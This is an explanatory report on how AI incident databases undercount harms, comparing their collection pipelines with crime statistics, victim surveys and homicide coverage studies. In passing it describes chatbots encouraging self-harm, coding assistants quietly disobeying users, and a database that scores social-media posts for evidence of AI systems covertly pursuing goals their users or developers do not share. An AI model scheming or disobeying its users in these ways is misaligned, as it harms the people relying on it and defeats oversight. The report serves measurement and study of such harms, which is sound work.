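# Reporting bias in AI incident databases built from news and social media: lessons from crime statistics and crime mapping

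## How an event becomes an entry in a crime map or an AI incident database

An AI incident database is a public catalogue of cases in which an artificial intelligence system harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something. Typical entries describe a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, or a face-recognition match leading police to arrest the wrong person. Editors or software compile most of these databases from news articles, and at least one newer project uses posts on the social network X. Researchers and officials consult them to learn which harms are common and whether they are growing. News coverage is poor evidence for either, because journalists choose striking stories and are less likely to report the thousandth case of a familiar failure.

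Criminologists have long faced a similar problem. Crime maps rely mostly on police-recorded crime, meaning offences that the police learned of and recorded as crimes. Many offences are never recorded. To find out how many, and which, criminologists have surveyed random samples of people about their experiences of crime, compared press reports with registers such as death certificates, and audited police files. No published study seems to have applied these methods to an AI incident database as a whole. Whether they would work there depends first on how crime records and AI incident records are created.

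### From an offence to a point on a map

Before a crime shows up on a map, someone must notice it, someone must tell the police, an officer must record it as a crime, and an analyst must be able to give it a location.

Each stage loses cases. Many drug offences have no direct victim to report them, as the criminologists David Buil-Gil, Jose Pina-Sánchez, Ian Brunton-Smith and Alexandru Cernat note in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Victims who do notice a crime often don't report it. According to the same article, up to 67% of damage offences, 63% of personal property offences and 61% of threats are unknown to the police. Police forces also differ in how they turn reports into records, and the records lost their official status as UK National Statistics in 2014 because of growing evidence that they were inaccurate. The last stage is assigning a location,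 which is easy for a burglary but hard for a phone that disappeared somewhere along a bus route. The mapmaker must either omit the phone's disappearance or place it at a substitute location, such as the victim's home.

Events that happened but appear in no record make up the *dark figure*, a phrase Albert Biderman and Albert Reiss used in the title of a 1967 article on crime. The missing share varies between cities, between neighbourhoods and from year to year, which can distort comparisons. If the police missed 60% of burglaries in every neighbourhood, a map would show too few burglaries but still rank the neighbourhoods correctly. But if two districts each have 100 burglaries, and victims report 70 in one and 35 in the other, the map shows the first as twice as dangerous.

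*Selection bias* is distortion that arises because some kinds of event are more likely than others to enter the record. *Description bias* is error or slant in how the record describes the events it includes. If an officer logs a robbery as a theft, or enters the police station's address instead of the scene's, the total number of recorded crimes doesn't change, but the map is wrong.

### From an AI failure to a database entry

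*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a funnel of six filters for AI incidents: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Its reasoning comes from epidemiology rather than criminology, but the problem has a similar structure. To illustrate the filters, the paper gives the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down residents of certain postcodes.

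Someone has to notice a harm before it can be recorded. Each rejected applicant, for example, sees only one refusal, and a pattern of harm is visible only to someone who compares thousands of them. Engineers with full access to a system miss problems too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors raised 38.3% of the cases.

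The next step is attribution, which means recognizing that an AI system had a part in the harm. An applicant who is refused credit may blame the bank, or a late payment years ago, without suspecting that a model was involved. Victims of a skillful fraud have a similar problem, because they may not realize that a crime caused their loss, whereas burglary victims do.

Someone must then record the event, and the record must survive and reach a person willing to report it. Companies may have a commercial reason not to disclose what they know. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers and deployers can gather full data about their own systems, while public databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered. For example, complaints in a lender's files don't enter these databases until someone discloses them.

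Capture means that the report reaches the database. A careful article in a regional newspaper can sit online for years without any contributor reading it. Finally, the report must be within scope, meaning that it fits the database's definition of an incident. Scope differs from the other filters because rejecting a report at this stage is a decision about what to count, not an oversight. Scope hardly matters in the credit-scoring example, because nobody sues, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

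The two chains correspond only roughly. Noticing a crime corresponds to detection and attribution together, and telling the police corresponds to disclosure. A police officer then writes the entry and decides whether the event was an offence, which combines what are separate steps for AI: recording, capture and scope. The police also cover a fixed territory and take reports as part of their job. Apart from a few narrow legal duties on AI companies, nothing comparable exists for AI failures.

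The *inclusion probability* of a kind of event is the chance that such an event gets through the whole chain into a given database. Mengesha and colleagues rate it high for sudden, dramatic, plainly AI-related harm to vocal English-speaking victims, such as a fatal crash of an autonomous vehicle that a regulator investigates. They rate it low for slow and diffuse harm to people with few resources. Technical failures are also less likely to be included. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue that events are more newsworthy when they involve novelty, emotion, a human story or measurable harm such as a death, so the press seldom reports a coding assistant that quietly disobeys its user. This is plausible, but it is an inference from how news works rather than a measurement of how often such failures go unreported.

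### Entries as a product of three numbers

A raw count of incidents, Mengesha and colleagues observe, mixes three things: how readily people notice and report a harm, how widely the technology is in use, and how often each use does harm. They call the scale of use *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven or conversations held. They do not write the relation as a formula, but it is a simple product:

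**expected entries = exposure × harm per exposure × inclusion probability**

Their case study supplies rough numbers for all three. It concerns conversations in 2025 in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and it counts as harmful those in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. Working from OpenAI's published rates and from estimates of chatbot use, they arrive at about 12 million conversations of this kind, of which about 4 million went wrong. A language-model search of the AI Incident Database (AIID), where human editors review reports that contributors submit, turned up 12 matching entries. Twelve out of 4 million is an inclusion probability of about three in a million, and the identity reads:

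12,000,000 × 1/3 × 0.000003 = 12

The figure is uncertain. The 4 million assumes that one company's rates hold across the whole industry, and many of those conversations would fall outside AIID's scope, because a bad answer without a documented consequence does not normally qualify. Of the 12 entries, only six concern individual people; three report safety tests, and three are composite stories that each cover many cases. Even if the result is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the database holds only a tiny fraction of these events.

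An event can have a tiny chance of entering the database without any single dramatic failure of reporting, because the chances of passing each filter multiply. If *p*₁ is the chance of passing detection, *p*₂ the chance of then passing attribution, and so on up to *p*₆, the inclusion probability is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₆. Nobody has measured these pass rates, so the ones used here are invented. If 10,000 events each pass every filter with probability 0.9, the database records about 5,314 of them, because 0.9⁶ is 0.531. If another 10,000 pass each filter with probability 0.3, it records about seven, because 0.3⁶ is 0.000729. The second kind of event is a third as likely to pass each filter, but it appears in the database 1/729 as often. A reader who compared the two counts would conclude that the second problem barely exists, even though the two are equally common.

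One strict filter can have much the same effect on its own. If events pass each of five filters with probability 0.9 and a sixth, disclosure, with probability 0.01, about 59 of 10,000 get through. Even if the database caught every published report, that number would rise only to about 66.

In principle, anyone who knows the inclusion probability can correct for the missing events by dividing by it. Suppose an event has inclusion probability *p* and gets the weight 1/*p* if it is recorded. It then contributes 1/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which averages 1. The weights of all recorded events therefore add up, on average, to the number of events that happened. For example, 5,314 divided by 0.531 is about 10,000, and so is 7.29 (the unrounded average behind "about seven") divided by 0.000729. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It also works when *p* differs between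 kinds of event, provided each record gets the weight for its own kind.

The method has two conditions, and both are hard to meet for AI. First, every event must have a probability above zero of being recorded. If a class of failure can never reach the database, perhaps because every case ends in a confidential settlement, no recorded event can represent it, and the estimate is the same whether there were ten such failures or ten million. Second, the probability must be known, and small errors in the pass rate at each filter multiply. If the true pass rate at each filter is 0.3 but an analyst assumes 0.35, the estimate drops from 10,000 to about 4,000.

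Chance also matters when counts are this low. In the example with seven entries, each entry stands for about 1,372 events, so the estimate would be about 5,500 events in a year that happened to yield four entries and about 15,100 in a year with eleven, even if the actual number of events stayed the same. For the count of 5,314, chance moves the estimate by only about 1%.

### How the AI collections work

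Four collections appear repeatedly in research on AI incidents, and they differ in nearly everything that affects which incidents they include. The sizes below for AIID and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, are Mengesha and colleagues' figures for mid-2026. The figure for AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies, is the 1,478 entries that *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used. The total for the Loss of Control Observatory, which gathers accounts of AI misbehaviour from X, comes from Shaffer Shane and colleagues.

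| Collection | Raw material | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | 1,460 incidents |
| AIM | News articles, sorted automatically | Incidents: actual harm of listed kinds. Hazards: events that could plausibly lead to it | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| AIAAIC | Public sources, reviewed by hand | Public events that do or could do harm, and controversies; covers algorithms and automation as well as AI | 1,478 entries |
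| The Observatory | Posts on X with a screenshot or a link to a chat | Evidence that an AI system acted covertly or against the intentions of the people running it | 698 incidents, October 2025 to March 2026 |

According to the AI Incident Database (AIID), its early collectors took keywords from links they already had, searched Google, and opened whatever looked relevant in the top three pages of results. The database now depends on submissions, of which it had 5,866 by mid-2026. Mengesha and colleagues learned from correspondence that most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles rather than searching for them. There are also few contributors, and the AIID leaderboard credits one of them, lead editor Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 reports, about 57% of all submissions. What gets captured must therefore depend heavily on what he reads and how much time he has, a reliance on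 one person that few police forces share.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out five questions that editors use to decide whether an event becomes an entry. Is there a specific event? Can the source identify an AI system? Did the system help cause the harm, meaning that much the same harm would probably not have happened without it? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate? Invented legal citations count once a lawyer files them in court, but usually not if someone catches them in a private draft. A robot moving dangerously is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to stop it, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. Editors normally exclude service outages, laboratory demonstrations and general criticism of a product.

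AIM works without contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event into clusters. AIM takes the clusters that carry AI-related tags, roughly 1,000 a day. A small language model discards the ones that look irrelevant, and a larger model labels the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles in each cluster, and the cluster takes the most common label. Another model writes the title, summary, type of harm and severity from three leading articles. This can introduce description bias, because a mistake in those articles passes into the entry. The same model also checks whether the event matches one already in the collection. The OECD puts the daily yield at around 10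 incidents and hazards in one place and at 30 in another.

AIAAIC started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and it still covers more than harm. Anyone may submit a case through its form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, which lists demonstrable harm and controversies to which secrecy about a system contributed as particular interests. AIAAIC's definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues reproduce, requires that an event "becomes public". Read literally, this definition leaves no dark figure of unrecorded incidents that stayed secret, because a secret failure does not count as an incident.

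The Observatory collects incidents from social media without relying on journalists. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched X for posts that mention AI together with words for deceit, disobedience or alarm, and that include an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model, instructed to keep anything doubtful, passed 183,420 of them. A stronger model then scored those out of nine for evidence of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the system's users or developers do not share) or related behaviour. A threshold of five left 895 posts. Merging duplicates reduced these to 698 incidents. A threshold of six would have reduced the total to 182.

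The MIT AI Incident Tracker often appears beside these four. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) explains that the tracker relabels AIID's records, so it adds no coverage of its own. Agreement between the tracker and AIID is therefore not evidence that either is complete.

An entry doesn't represent the same unit in every database. In August 2026 AIM added a single entry, the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), from a news story about more than 300 incidents that the Observatory had logged separately in July. One event can also produce several entries. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composite stories. The identity above assumes that an event produces at most one entry, so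 researchers need to decide what unit they are counting before they divide by an inclusion probability.

Sometimes it is not obvious what should count as one incident. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. An editor could record this as a single incident or as one for each family. It is also unclear when the algorithm entered the process and when the harm ended. Burglaries rarely raise these questions, and police forces have rules for the cases that do.

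In the October 2026 edition of their guide, AIID editors Atherton and McGregor tell researchers to treat the database as a selective record that probably over-represents wealthy countries and prominent companies. They add that a lack of entries for a country or sector does not show that nothing went wrong there, and they warn against reading incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage bias. The OECD likewise accepts that AIM probably holds only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards, but neither it nor AIID's editors estimate what share is missing.

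## Victim surveys compared with police records

Police records don't show how many victims never reported a crime, so criminologists estimate that number with a *victim survey*. Interviewers ask a random sample of people what crimes they have suffered recently, whether or not anyone told the police. Criminologists use the answers to estimate the total number of crimes and the share reported to the police.

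### How interviewers find unreported crimes

The US National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) began in the early 1970s. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025), a typical year's sample has about 240,000 people aged 12 or older in about 150,000 households. Each household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and Census Bureau interviewers contact it every six months to ask about crimes in the previous six.

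The interviewer first reads out short cues, asking whether anyone has attacked or threatened the respondent with a weapon, thrown something at them, or attacked them at home, at work or at school. Respondents should mention an attack even if they are unsure that it was a crime, because people often don't think of violence by a relative or acquaintance as a crime and would answer no to a blunter question. Anyone who says yes then goes through a detailed incident report. The survey's staff classify the offence from the facts in it, so victims don't need to know the legal difference between a robbery and a theft. The report also covers whether anyone told the police, and why or why not.

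The Crime Survey for England and Wales works the same way but asks people to recall a longer period. According to the Office for National Statistics, interviewers ask household residents face to face about the 12 months before the interview. Nelson (2026), in *Lawless Britain*, puts the sample at about 30,000 people and the latest estimate at 939,000 violent incidents in the year to June 2026.

### Who tells the police

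For 2024, Tapp and Coen estimate 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people aged 12 or older in the United States, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.3 to 26.3. A victimization is one person suffering one crime, so a robbery of two people counts twice. The police heard about 11.2 of the 23.3, or 48%. That average covers very different offences:

| Offence | Share reported, 2023 | Share reported, 2024 | 95% interval for 2024 |
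|---|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% | 10–37% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% | 33–48% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% | 58–80% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% | 63–84% |

The intervals extend 1.96 of Tapp and Coen's standard errors on either side of the estimate. The jump in robbery reporting from 42% to 73% is hard to trust. On the published standard errors, chance alone would rarely produce it, but it is also hard to explain why robbery victims would become so much more willing to call the police within a year while rape victims became half as likely to. The 2024 figures rest on half the usual sample, because the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave the other half a new questionnaire. With 2.2 robberies per 1,000 people, a sample of 109,341 contains a few hundred robberies at most. Analysts who need a reporting rate for robbery would do better to pool several years.

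Reporting also varies with the victim's age and the type of crime. The police heard about 22% of violent victimizations of people aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% for those aged 65 or older. They heard about 75% of car thefts and 25% of thefts other than burglary and car theft.

Tapp and Coen list several reasons why victims don't report crimes to the police. Some fear reprisals, and some don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others believe that the police could not or would not help, or regard the crime as a personal matter or too trivial. A teenager punched by a classmate might have all of these reasons, while someone whose car is stolen from the drive has almost none.

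The newer *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives a rate of 25.7 violent victimizations per 1,000 people for 2025, but not the shares reported to police. This rate comes from a new questionnaire, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 rate of 23.3, which came from the old one. In 2024 the Bureau split its sample at random and used the old questionnaire in one half and the new one in the other, where the rate was 28.7. On the new questionnaire, the rate was therefore slightly lower in 2025 than in 2024, by an amount that could be due to chance.

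Because the split was random, the two halves should have experienced about the same amount of crime, so most of the gap must come from the questions. Rape and sexual assault rose from 2.0 to 3.2 per 1,000 people, while robbery stayed at 2.2. The crime analyst Jeff Asher observes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out -- Sort Of* (2026) that offences more likely to go unreported generally showed larger differences. Car theft is an exception, because most victims report it but its rate still rose from 6.3 to 8.9 per 1,000 households.

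Surveys therefore have a dark figure too, and it probably overlaps with the one in police records. The overlap makes reporting rates look too high. Suppose 100 assaults happen and victims report 40 of them. If interviewers hear about 36 of the reported assaults but only 30 of the 60 unreported ones, the survey's reporting rate will be 36 out of 66, or 55%, when the true rate is 40%. Refusals can have the same effect. In 2025, 53% of eligible households took part, as did 78% of the eligible people in them, so the Bureau interviewed about 41% of the people it hoped to. Weighting can restore the right balance of ages and sexes, but it cannot help if victims are less willing to talk than other people of the same age and sex.

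### Dividing the police count by the reporting rate

The correction itself is one division, made separately for each offence and, where the sample allows, for each group of victims:

**estimated crimes = police-recorded crimes ÷ share reported to police**

*Crime Known to Law Enforcement, 2024* (Remrey and Smith, 2026) gives a police figure of 896,820 aggravated assaults for 2024. Dividing by the 2024 reporting rate of 69.1% yields about 1.30 million assaults, within 3% of the survey's direct estimate of 1.34 million. Some of that agreement is luck, because the 95% interval for the reporting rate gives a range of 1.12 to 1.54 million, and the 2023 rate of 57.1% would have given 1.57 million.

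The two sources match much less closely for robbery. The police recorded 237,640 individual victims, and dividing by the survey's reporting rate of 0.734 gives about 324,000. The survey's direct estimate is almost twice that, at 642,150. This implies that the police heard about some 471,000 robbery victimizations and recorded half that number. Officers may have recorded some of these robberies as thefts or assaults. They may also have failed to record some at all, a problem that the Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) examines in England and Wales. The survey's estimates of robbery and of its reporting rate could also both be inaccurate.

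The formula corrects only for unreported crimes. If *N* crimes happen, people report a share *r*, and the police record a share *q* of the reported crimes under the right heading, the police count is *N* × *r* × *q*. Dividing by *r* leaves *N* × *q*. For aggravated assault, *q* seems to have been close to 1, and for robbery about 0.5. Victim surveys and police counts can also diverge over time. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) is an official comparison of the two.

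A national victim survey can give a national total, but its sample contains too few victims in any one district to count crimes there. The police have a location for most of the crimes they record, so a mapmaker can estimate the crimes in a district by dividing the police count there by the survey's reporting rate.

The choice of reporting rate affects the map. Suppose the police recorded 100 violent crimes in each of two districts, all against teenagers in the first and all against people over 65 in the second. The overall rate of 47.9% would give an estimate of 209 violent crimes in each district. The rates for each age group would give 457 in the first and 174 in the second.

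### Estimating reporting rates for small places

Reporting depends on more than age. People in one district may trust the police less than people of the same age elsewhere, and a national rate would not show that. A rate based on the district's own respondents would reflect the difference, but there may be only a handful of them. Statisticians handle this with *small-area estimation*, which combines the few local answers with a model's prediction. David Buil-Gil and colleagues have applied it to the Crime Survey for England and Wales to estimate crimes unknown to the police in small areas.

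In a common version, the analyst first fits a model across all districts that predicts the reporting rate from things known everywhere, such as age structure, income and housing. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the prediction and the local survey result:

**estimate = *w* × local result + (1 − *w*) × model prediction**

The weight *w* is *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*), where *A* is the variance of true district rates around the model's predictions and *B* is the sampling variance of the local result. *B* shrinks as the number of respondents in a district grows, so the district's own answers get more weight.

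In an invented example, eight assault victims in a district took part in the survey, and two of them had told the police. The survey's estimate of the local reporting rate is 25%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The model predicts 45% for a district of this kind, and true rates typically lie about 10 points from the prediction. Squaring the model's 10-point error and the survey's 15-point error gives *A* = 0.01 and *B* ≈ 0.023, so *w* is about 0.3 and the combined estimate is 39%. If the police recorded 100 assaults there, the corrected figure is about 256, compared with 400 from the survey answers alone. With 200 victims in the sample, *w* would exceed 0.9 and the model's prediction would barely affect the estimate.

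A drawback of the model is that it makes unusual places look more ordinary than they are. If people in a district distrust the police for a reason that none of the model's variables reflects, the model moves the district's estimate toward the average of similar districts, and the corrected map still shows too little crime there. This effect is strongest where the survey has the fewest respondents.

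### What a survey of AI harm would need

A survey of AI harm could borrow much of this design. It would need a random sample, a fixed period to ask about, and cues that describe experiences without requiring respondents to know whether AI was involved. "Has anyone phoned you pretending to be a relative and asked for money?" is a better opening question than "Have you been the victim of a voice clone (a synthetic copy of someone's voice)?" Questions about AI, and about whom the victim told, would come afterwards.

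In a study published in 2024, Rebecca Umbach and colleagues asked more than 16,000 people in ten countries about one such harm, sexual deepfakes, which are fake intimate images made with AI. About 2.2% of respondents, or roughly 350 people, said they had been victims. If half of a group that size had told someone in authority, a survey would measure that share to within about five percentage points. But if the victims were spread evenly over ten countries, each country would have only 35, and the margin would grow to about 17 points. Small-area estimation, applied to countries instead of districts, could help if something measurable predicts how readily victims come forward.

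Rarer harms need far larger samples. If one person in 1,000 suffers a harm in a year, a survey of 10,000 people will include about ten victims. Estimating the reporting rate to within five percentage points takes about 384 victims, which means interviewing about 384,000 people, well above the usual size of the NCVS. Adding a few questions to an existing crime survey would cost much less than running a new one, but the survey would still reach too few people to give that precision for a harm this rare.

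The multiplier is also hard to estimate for AI harm. A crime survey can measure the share of victims who went to the police because that share is large, but hardly any victims of AI harm end up in a news-based database. If a survey found 350 victims and no database had recorded any of their cases, the usual rule of thumb would put the true share between zero and 3 ÷ 350, or about 0.9%. The multiplier would then be at least 117, with no upper limit. Mengesha and colleagues' figures for chatbots and self-harm imply an inclusion probability of three in a million. If the real probability were anywhere near that, a survey would need about a million victims to expect three recorded cases.

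Researchers can still use a survey by dividing the number of matching database entries by the survey's estimate of all victims, as with the chatbot figures. They could then apply the resulting inclusion probability to years without a survey, but only if press interest and editors' habits had stayed much the same. They would also have to remove composite entries.

The ordinary multiplier is more promising for organizations that victims contact directly, such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online fraud. If a survey finds that 30% of voice-clone victims complain to such a center, and the center has logged 3,000 cases, the estimate is 10,000. This assumes that the center files the complaints under the right heading, which it may not. Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, notes that some voice-clone cases are counted in statistics on business email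 compromise, a broader type of fraud in which criminals impersonate colleagues or suppliers. If half of the 3,000 complaints were filed under that heading instead, the estimate would fall to 5,000, which would be too low for the same reason as the robbery estimate.

Raza's paper argues for research priorities and contains no new victim survey, but it suggests where one would most change our understanding of AI harms. Each faked video of a politician attracts heavy coverage, while individual cases of voice-clone fraud and sexual deepfakes made by classmates attract little, even though Raza judges that these do far more harm overall. That judgment rests partly on complaint figures and AIID entries, which, as Raza acknowledges, have reporting biases of their own. A random-sample survey could check it without depending on who complained or what journalists found interesting.

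### Harms that victims cannot recognize

A survey can only find harms that people know they suffered. In a survey of AI harm, they must also know that AI played a part, and how often they know this varies a great deal.

Victims of voice-clone fraud usually discover that they have lost money, but they may never learn whether the caller used a cloned voice or was a good mimic on a bad line. Errors in both directions are likely, and when the harm is rare, false reports can outnumber real ones. Suppose that 50 people in a sample of 10,000 have received a voice-clone call, and all of them say so. If just 1% of the other 9,950 wrongly believe that they have too, the survey records about 150 victims, of whom two-thirds are mistaken. Detailed questions about the call would not fix this, because respondents don't know whether the voice was cloned. The survey would give a sound estimate of impersonation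 fraud by phone but a poor one of the share involving AI. To improve the second estimate, researchers could ask a subsample of victims for recordings and have specialists examine them.

Attribution is easier for sexual deepfakes because a victim who sees the image knows it is false, but the victim may never see it. Raza describes a South Korean case from August 2024 that involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, in which the images circulated mainly through encrypted group chats. A survey would count only victims who had found out about the images. It would also have to include children. The NCVS starts at age 12, but the main figures in the Office for National Statistics' *Crime in England and Wales* cover people aged 16 and over.

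Harmful chatbot advice presents the opposite problem. Users generally know they are talking to an AI system, but they may not recognize the advice as bad. Someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's suggestion and then feels ill may blame the original illness. Interviewers could ask what the chatbot recommended and what happened next, and leave the judgment to medical reviewers, much as NCVS staff classify offences from the facts. This would catch some cases the user had missed, as long as the user remembered the conversation.

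Automated refusal of credit is the hardest case, because applicants seldom know that a model was involved or that its decision was wrong. Rewording the survey question can't solve this, and applying the multiplier makes the gap harder to see. If a faulty model wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 200 of them suspect it, and 20 of those complain to a regulator, a survey that finds only the 200 will put the reporting rate at 10%. Dividing 20 complaints by 0.10 then gives an estimate of 200 victims, which leaves out the other 800 but appears to be corrected for underreporting.

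A different kind of survey could detect some unfair treatment that its victims don't notice. Interviewers could ask everyone whether they had been refused credit, without asking whether the refusal was unjust, and collect their postcode, income, debts and payment history. If people in certain postcodes were refused more often than people elsewhere with similar finances, the pattern would appear in the data even if no respondent had noticed it. This would give investigators a reason to ask the lender about it, but it would not prove that an AI system was responsible, since a human loan officer can produce the same pattern. Respondents also may not know their own credit history well enough for a fair comparison.

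Crime surveys have similar blind spots, and statisticians fill some of them with data from other sources. The NCVS and its counterpart in England and Wales both exclude homicide because murder victims can't be interviewed. A survey of AI harms would likewise miss anyone who died after a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Crime surveys also miss fraud that the victim never notices, just as a survey of AI harms would miss the unjust credit refusal. The England and Wales survey also leaves out crimes often called victimless, such as drug possession. The closest AI equivalent may be a coding assistant that ignores an instruction without doing visible damage, because only the user could report it and may not have checked.

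Household surveys also miss crimes against organizations. In one of the best-known deepfake frauds, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million in 2024 after a video call with synthetic colleagues. Neither of the two national surveys would record this as a loss to the company. To address this gap, the British Home Office commissioned a separate survey of businesses to run from 2012, after an official review of crime statistics recommended it, according to the Office for National Statistics. A similar survey for AI could ask companies about fraud against them and about failures in the AI systems they use. It would need strong guarantees of confidentiality, and even then companies would probably report fraud more completely than failures.

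## News coverage compared with complete registers

Victim surveys leave out homicide, but it is the easiest crime for researchers to use to check press coverage. Almost every killing produces a death certificate and a police file, whether or not the press reports it. These records come close to a *register*, a list kept independently of the news that should include every event of one kind. Registers also have gaps, and American death records miss many killings by police, but the gaps are small for ordinary homicide. Researchers can therefore look up every victim in a newspaper's archive and measure how much coverage each group of victims received.

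### Which killings reach the newspaper

In a 1998 paper, Susan Sorenson, Julie Manz and Richard Berk compared more than 9,000 homicides in Los Angeles County from 1990 to 1994 with coverage in the *Los Angeles Times*. The newspaper gave more attention to killings of women, children and elderly people, to killings by strangers, and to killings in wealthier neighbourhoods. It gave less attention to Black and Hispanic victims and to victims who had not finished high school. Most of the county's victims were young men, so the most heavily covered cases were among the least typical.

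Kailey White, Forrest Stuart and Shannon Morrissey (2021) examined news coverage of everyone killed in Chicago in 2016. Victims killed in mostly Black or Hispanic neighbourhoods received less coverage than those killed in mostly white ones, and were less likely to be portrayed as complex people with lives beyond the crime. A database built from those articles would be more likely to miss these victims, and its entries on the ones it included would be less detailed, because editors can only summarize what reporters wrote.

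### Crime databases built from news

Searching many outlets makes up for some of the omissions of any single newspaper. Staff at the Gun Violence Archive, an American non-profit, search thousands of news, police and government sources every day for reports of shootings. Ariana Gobaud and colleagues (2023) compared the archive with police records of shootings in Chicago, Cincinnati, New York and Philadelphia. The archive held about 81% of the shootings in the police data, and 99% of its entries matched a police record. It was more complete for shootings that killed someone or had several victims than for those that injured one person.

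When a database is this complete, a bias toward severe cases distorts its figures only slightly. Suppose a city has 100 shootings, 20 of them fatal, and a database catches 95% of the fatal ones and 78% of the rest. It then holds about 81 shootings, 19 of them fatal, so the fatal share appears to be 23% instead of 20%. The distortion can be far larger when a database catches 80% of the worst cases and 1% of the mild ones, which may be closer to the situation with AI incidents.

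The Gun Violence Archive also benefits from police forces that announce shootings and local reporters who routinely write them up. AI incident databases have no comparable source of daily announcements about AI failures.

Some events are missing from a database because they fall outside its definition of an incident. Steven Chermak, Joshua Freilich and colleagues (2012) compared several lists of killings by far-right extremists in the United States and found that the lists held different killings, partly because their compilers used different criteria. One compiler may count any murder by a white supremacist, while another counts only murders with a political motive. Comparing a news-built database with a register will therefore make the database look less complete than it is, unless events outside the database's definition are first removed from the register.

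Duplicates cause the opposite error. Laura Po and Federica Rollo mapped crime in the Italian city of Modena from the reports of local online newspapers. Their software extracts the type of crime, the place and the date from each article. Two newspapers often report the same burglary, so the software compares articles by place, time and wording and merges those that seem to describe one event. One burglary appears as two points on the map if the matching is too strict, while two burglaries on the same street in the same week become one if it is too loose. Overly strict matching also makes selection bias worse, because the crimes that journalists find most interesting produce the most articles and so the most duplicates.

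AIM can count a long-running story more than once. According to the OECD, the system adds articles to an event for four days, and an article that appears later is likely to become a separate event. Mengesha and colleagues point out that articles about an AI incident often appear months or years afterwards. If a death linked to a chatbot leads to a lawsuit, a hearing and a settlement, it could therefore become four entries, while a case that one newspaper reports once becomes one.

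### How coverage of AI differs between countries and outlets

There is no general register of AI failures, so most studies of AI news compare outlets with one another. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language outlets in six countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They searched a global news index for 40 terms related to AI and managed to download 31,252 articles. They used a language model to identify 12,385 articles that described at least one negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into seven categories. For four of these categories, the table gives the share of each country's articles that mention the category. One article can mention several categories.

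| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

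The differences are larger than chance would produce in every category except privacy and security. Their cause is harder to determine. South African newspapers may write more about economic harm because their editors care more about inequality, or because AI does more economic harm there. The homicide studies could separate these two kinds of explanation by using a list of deaths, but no comparable list of AI harms exists. The articles also include warnings about future harm, which would not count as incidents.

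Allaham and colleagues could download only 17.5% of the articles they had selected, often because of paywalls. This also makes the sample a less reliable guide to AI databases, because *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which both charge readers, are among AIID's largest sources.

An outlet's politics also affects its coverage. Allaham and colleagues found that 36.1% of articles in right-leaning American outlets mentioned discrimination or toxic content, compared with 24.9% in left-leaning ones. The two groups mostly wrote about different things. Right-leaning outlets reported on chatbots that seemed biased against conservatives, and on a Google image generator that drew America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on the arrest of a heavily pregnant woman after a false face-recognition match.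 A database that drew mainly on one group could list a normal-looking number of discrimination incidents and still lack most of those the other group reported.

AIM has some protection against the slant of a single outlet. A model writes each entry from three articles, which must come from different outlets, and the OECD ranks outlets within their own countries so that large American ones don't always come first. These measures affect how AIM describes an event, but they don't help with events that no outlet covered.

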